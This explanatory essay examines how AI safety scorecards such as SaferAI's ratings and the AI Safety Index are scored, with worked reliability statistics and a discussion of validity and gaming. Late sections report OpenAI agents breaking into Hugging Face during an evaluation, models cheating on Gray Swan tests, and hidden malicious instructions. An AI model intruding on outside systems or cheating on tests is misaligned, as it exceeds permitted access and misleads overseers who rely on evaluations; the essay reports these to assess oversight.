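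Paired comparison's most serious limit is that it can't show whether any company is good enough. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves all the probabilities the same, since 3/(3 + 1) and 30/(30 + 10) are both 3/4. If every company became half as safe, an expert who preferred one to another would probably still do so.

A panel can partly fix this by adding an invented company to the list, described so that it only just meets the standard the panel would accept. The experts then compare it with the real companies. This brings back a benchmark case, but the experts only have to judge which of two companies is better, not how far apart they are. If they prefer the invented company every time, the formula can't estimate how large the gap is, but the panel can still report that no real company met its standard.

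## How far can the resulting scores be trusted?

Even a well-trained panel with clear level descriptions can publish misleading scores. Seven other experts might have scored the companies differently (a question of reliability), or the scores might reflect something other than how safely a company behaves (a question of validity). Reliability is easier to check because it takes only a second set of scores and some arithmetic.

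### Three ways to count agreement

Suppose three experts score six companies on the five-level scale for outside testing:

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Weber | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Osei | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Weber always gives one point more than Adeyemi. Osei gives the same scores as Adeyemi except for company F, where he overlooked a document. Whether Weber or Osei agrees more closely with Adeyemi depends on the measure of agreement.

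*Percentage agreement* is the share of companies to which two raters give the same score. Osei matches Adeyemi on five companies out of six, or 83%, and Weber matches Adeyemi on none. The measure is easy to understand, but it treats small and large differences the same and doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If nearly every company deserves a 0, a rater who always writes 0 without reading anything will agree with a careful rater on nearly every company.

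*Weighted kappa* deals with both problems. In one common form, you square the gap between the two raters' scores for each company, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. You then divide the average squared gap by the average you would get from pairing the two raters' scores at random, and subtract the result from 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Weber and Adeyemi's average squared gap is 1 and random pairing gives 2.83, so their kappa is 1 − 1/2.83 = 0.65. Osei and Adeyemi's average is 1.5 and random pairing gives 1.83, so their kappa is only 0.18.

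The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the companies. One version counts differences in the experts' severity as disagreement, and Weber and Adeyemi get 0.69 on it. Another ignores severity, and they get a perfect 1 because the gaps between companies are the same in both experts' scores. Osei and Adeyemi get 0.21 on both versions. The second version is enough for a scorecard that only ranks companies, but a scorecard whose grades have a fixed meaning needs the first.

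The choice of agreement measure affects how reliable real scores look. In the study of the White House pledges, two of the researchers independently answered all 480 yes-or-no questions (30 for each of 16 companies) and gave the same answer to 75.6% of them. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but the figure includes agreement by chance. About 53% of the final answers were yes. If both scorers said yes at that rate, they would have agreed on about half the questions by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

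That level of agreement is respectable for questions as vague as whether a company "advances privacy", but the disagreement matters for close rankings. The scorers disagreed on about seven questions per company, while OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, 83.3% to 80.0%, is a difference of one question.

### Separating severity from quality

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, splits the variation in scores by its source. If every expert scores every company, the companies' averages show how much the companies differ, and the experts' averages show how much the experts differ in severity. The remaining variation combines slips with individual experts' opinions about particular companies.

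For example, suppose experts grade companies from 0 to 4, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.50 between companies, 0.15 between experts and 0.34 from everything else. With one expert, differences between companies account for 0.50/0.99, or 51%, of the variance. Averaging several experts' grades divides the other two parts by the number of experts, so the companies' share rises to 75% with three experts and 88% with seven. Organisers can use these figures to decide how many experts they need.

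The *many-facet Rasch model*, an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, goes further and estimates each expert's severity. It assumes that the odds of a company getting a 3 instead of a 2 depend on four things:

ln(*P*₃/*P*₂) = company's quality − criterion's difficulty − expert's severity − difficulty of the step from 2 to 3

If the company's quality is 1.0 and the other three numbers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is 0, so a 2 and a 3 are equally likely. If the expert's severity is 1.3 instead of 0.3, the result is −1, and an expert choosing between those two scores gives the 3 only 27% of the time. The model finds the numbers that best fit the scores, so the estimate of a company's quality no longer depends on which experts scored it.

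V-Dem's model gives each expert separate thresholds. Here all the experts share the same steps, so seven experts scoring nine companies on one five-level criterion require 20 estimates instead of 44, which is still a lot for 63 scores. Neither method can distinguish an expert with a higher standard from one who uses the numbers differently, or detect a severity that all seven experts share. Correction with vignettes has the same limits.

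### Agreement after a discussion

When the two people scoring the White House pledges disagreed, all four researchers discussed the question until they settled on an answer. Stelling and colleagues likewise revised SaferAI's scores until "disagreements were minimal". Discussion may well improve scores, since a colleague can point out a passage that someone missed. But agreement reached through discussion is much weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than agreement between people who scored separately.

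Suppose two raters each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If the second rater defers to the first, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

The useful figure is how closely the experts agree before they discuss their scores, which in a Delphi study means the first round. Wang and colleagues published this figure. SaferAI doesn't have one, because only one researcher gave each first score. It could get one with fairly little work by asking an outsider to score a random tenth of its 780 combinations of company and criterion without seeing the existing scores.

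Agreement between scorecards is also limited evidence that the scores are right, because the scorecards are not fully independent. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in SaferAI's ratings, the AI Safety Index and the White House study, but all three rely heavily on the companies' own public documents. The AI Safety Index also uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for one of its six domains.

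### How far a grade can move by chance

OpenAI's overall score on the AI Safety Index fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions. Suppose seven reviewers' individual grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points, the square root of the sum of the two variances above (0.15 and 0.34). The standard error of their average, which is how far it would typically be off because of who was on the panel, is then 0.7/√7, or about 0.26. The drop of 0.03 is about a ninth of that, so we can't tell from it alone whether OpenAI's practices got worse.

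The 0.7 is an assumption, because the institute doesn't publish the spread of its reviewers' grades. A standard deviation of 0.4 would reduce the standard error to 0.15, which is still five times the change. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and with a standard deviation of 0.7, a domain graded by four reviewers would have a standard error of 0.35. Averaging six domains would reduce the overall error to about 0.11 if reviewers' errors were unrelated across domains. But someone who grades harshly in one domain probably does so in others, so the real error is likely higher.

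The panel stayed largely the same between the two editions, which makes changes over time more trustworthy than the grades themselves. If a reviewer always grades half a point too low, the error lowers both editions' scores by the same amount and doesn't affect the change between them. But even one new reviewer can affect it. If six reviewers would give a company the same grade and a new seventh grades it 0.7 points lower, the average falls by 0.1, more than three times OpenAI's decline.

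The level of the grades is more open to doubt. Axios notes that several panellists are prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, and the institute says that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". If all seven grade more harshly than most experts would, the standard error won't show it, because it measures only how much they differ from one another. The panel may be worried for good reasons, so shared concern isn't proof of bias. But a reader who is less worried about AI could reasonably trust the panel's ranking more than its F grades.

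Changes in scores over time are harder to trust when the scoring method also changes, as it did after SaferAI's first ratings. TIME reported in July 2025 that xAI's rating had risen from 0% to 18% in nine months, and SaferAI said its more detailed method explained some of the differences.

### Promises, disclosure and conduct

A panel could agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong internal practices but little documentation, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They write that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

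xAI shows how much a framework can leave out. The draft of its framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. A rater who reads only the final version will notice that it is vague, but not that xAI had already released a model beyond the limits in its own draft.

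Broader scorecards face a related difficulty because companies choose what outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute says this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that focusing on observable practices may undervalue things like safety culture. Its own survey gives some reason for concern, since the five companies that answered it in 2026 took the top five places in the index, ahead of the four that didn't.

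In December 2025, Meta was the only American company on the index that hadn't answered the survey (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). In the next edition, Meta answered and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Earlier, OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind partly by publishing its whistleblower policy and sharing information for the index (Future of Life Institute, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*).

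None of this shows that answering the survey caused the higher scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. Meta had also published a more detailed framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. But answering does help directly, because survey participation is one of the index's 37 indicators, and it probably helps indirectly by giving reviewers more to credit.

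In the White House study, the highest average score, 92%, is for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but many companies earned full marks because they don't make models that produce audio or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Both results follow from the scoring rules, so two careful raters would probably agree on them.

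The validity of the scores also depends on the weights, which reflect a judgment about what matters for safety. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Anthropic a point ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI scores higher on risk identification and risk analysis, and Anthropic's largest lead is in risk governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first.

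Other results don't depend on these four weights. Anthropic scores at least as high as nine of the other eleven companies on every dimension, so no weighting could put any of the nine ahead of it. A scorecard could easily show which of its rankings hold under any weighting. Readers would then know that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on SaferAI's weights, while its lead over G42 doesn't.

### Writing for the graders

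Once companies know what earns a score, they can write their documents to match. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative when people aim at it. The Future of Life Institute tells companies how to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". For four of the nine companies, its first recommendation is to publish a full safety framework, which a company could do without changing how it tests its models.

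Because SaferAI publishes the passages behind its scores, a company could copy its rivals' best commitments under its own name and reach the peer ceiling of 51%. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

A defender of scorecards might reply that they are partly meant to get companies to make these promises. Once a promise is public, employees, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it. Under California's law, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines make empty promises riskier, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we may". SaferAI marks that wording down, which gives companies a reason to keep "we will".

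Whistleblowing shows why a panel should check conduct as well as documents. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kulp that Google had improved by being more open about its whistleblower policy. In the next edition, reviewers found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had whistleblowing records that didn't match their policies. The index has separate indicators for the published policy, its quality and the company's record, so good wording alone can't earn full credit. A panel could do the same for other criteria, for example by asking each company for an occasion when an outside test delayed a release. It is much harder for a company to tailor its documents to a description that requires evidence of a past event.

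### What the companies object to

Google DeepMind told TIME in 2025 that SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index left out some of its safety work. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, agreed that DeepMind did some good safety research, but said it made few solid commitments. So the two sides disagree more about what deserves credit than about the facts. The objection applies less to the AI Safety Index, which counts research.

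NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, after placing last in 2026, said the index's approach doesn't suit a developer of open models. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and got no answer. Openness makes it almost impossible to protect a model against further training, but only one of the nine indicators for current harms concerns that protection. Even if removing that indicator raised Mistral's grade in the domain by a full point, its overall score would rise only from 0.33 to 0.50, which is still an F.

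Other replies are less useful to a panel. The American Bazaar quotes responses to one edition of the index. OpenAI pointed to the frameworks, evaluations and research it shares, and xAI sent what appears to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". OpenAI's answer is again about disclosure. A company that thinks its grade is wrong could make a stronger case by publishing the missing evidence or, where publication would help attackers, by letting someone independent examine it.

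### The break-in at Hugging Face

The institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 index on 3 June and ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, with a C+. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation, according to reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. The break-in happened after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so it does not by itself show that the reviewers got OpenAI wrong.

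But the institute thinks even the leaders fall far short, so the C+ did not mean that OpenAI was safe. It is also unclear which grade the break-in should count against. Risk assessment covers how well a company looks for dangers, and a company that runs few evaluations has few chances of an accident during one. Controlling models inside the company is part of existential safety, where OpenAI had a D+. People could therefore use the break-in to defend the index by citing the D+ or to discredit it by citing the C+.

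A single event should also change our opinion only moderately. Suppose a reader thought there was a 25% chance that OpenAI's practices were much worse than its grades suggested. If a break-in is twice as likely when that is true, the reader should now put the chance at 40%. This estimate assumes the other companies would have noticed and reported a similar break-in. If some wouldn't have, the comparison favours them.

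The reviewers' comments are more informative here than the letter. The institute described the period of internal use before outside groups finish their tests as "largely unassessed", and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of such use beforehand. The institute was warning about everyday use by staff, not evaluations, so it didn't predict the break-in, but it did point to danger from unreleased models.

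To find out whether scores predict safety, researchers would need to compare them with later incidents, much as the American military eventually checked whether its best-scoring bombardiers hit their targets. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as an incident, get reports from someone other than the companies, and allow for how much each company uses its models. They would also have to use grades given before each incident, because the index now has an indicator for major safety incidents. The break-in may lower OpenAI's next grade, for example, but that would not show that grades predict incidents.

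Such a record would take time to build. Suppose four high-scoring companies average one serious incident a year each, and four low-scoring companies average two. After three years, we would expect 12 incidents in the first group and 24 in the second. If incidents happen independently, the difference between the groups would typically vary by about √36 = 6 by chance, so a gap of 12 would be fairly convincing. If incidents were ten times rarer, collecting the same evidence would take thirty years. Researchers will therefore have to rely mostly on minor incidents and near misses, which may have different causes from catastrophes.

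Tests of the models themselves produce results sooner, but they don't give one clear ranking to compare with the scores. A few months after the break-in, an OpenAI model cheated least in the Gray Swan tests that iAfrica described in December 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often, yet the company's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed.

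A panel can learn more from a single incident by asking whether the safeguards it gave credit for worked. It can ask who noticed the problem first, whether the company's monitoring raised an alarm, and whether the person responsible could stop the work. Someone with access to the company's records could answer these questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Whether their findings improve public scores will depend on how independent the auditors are and how much they can publish.
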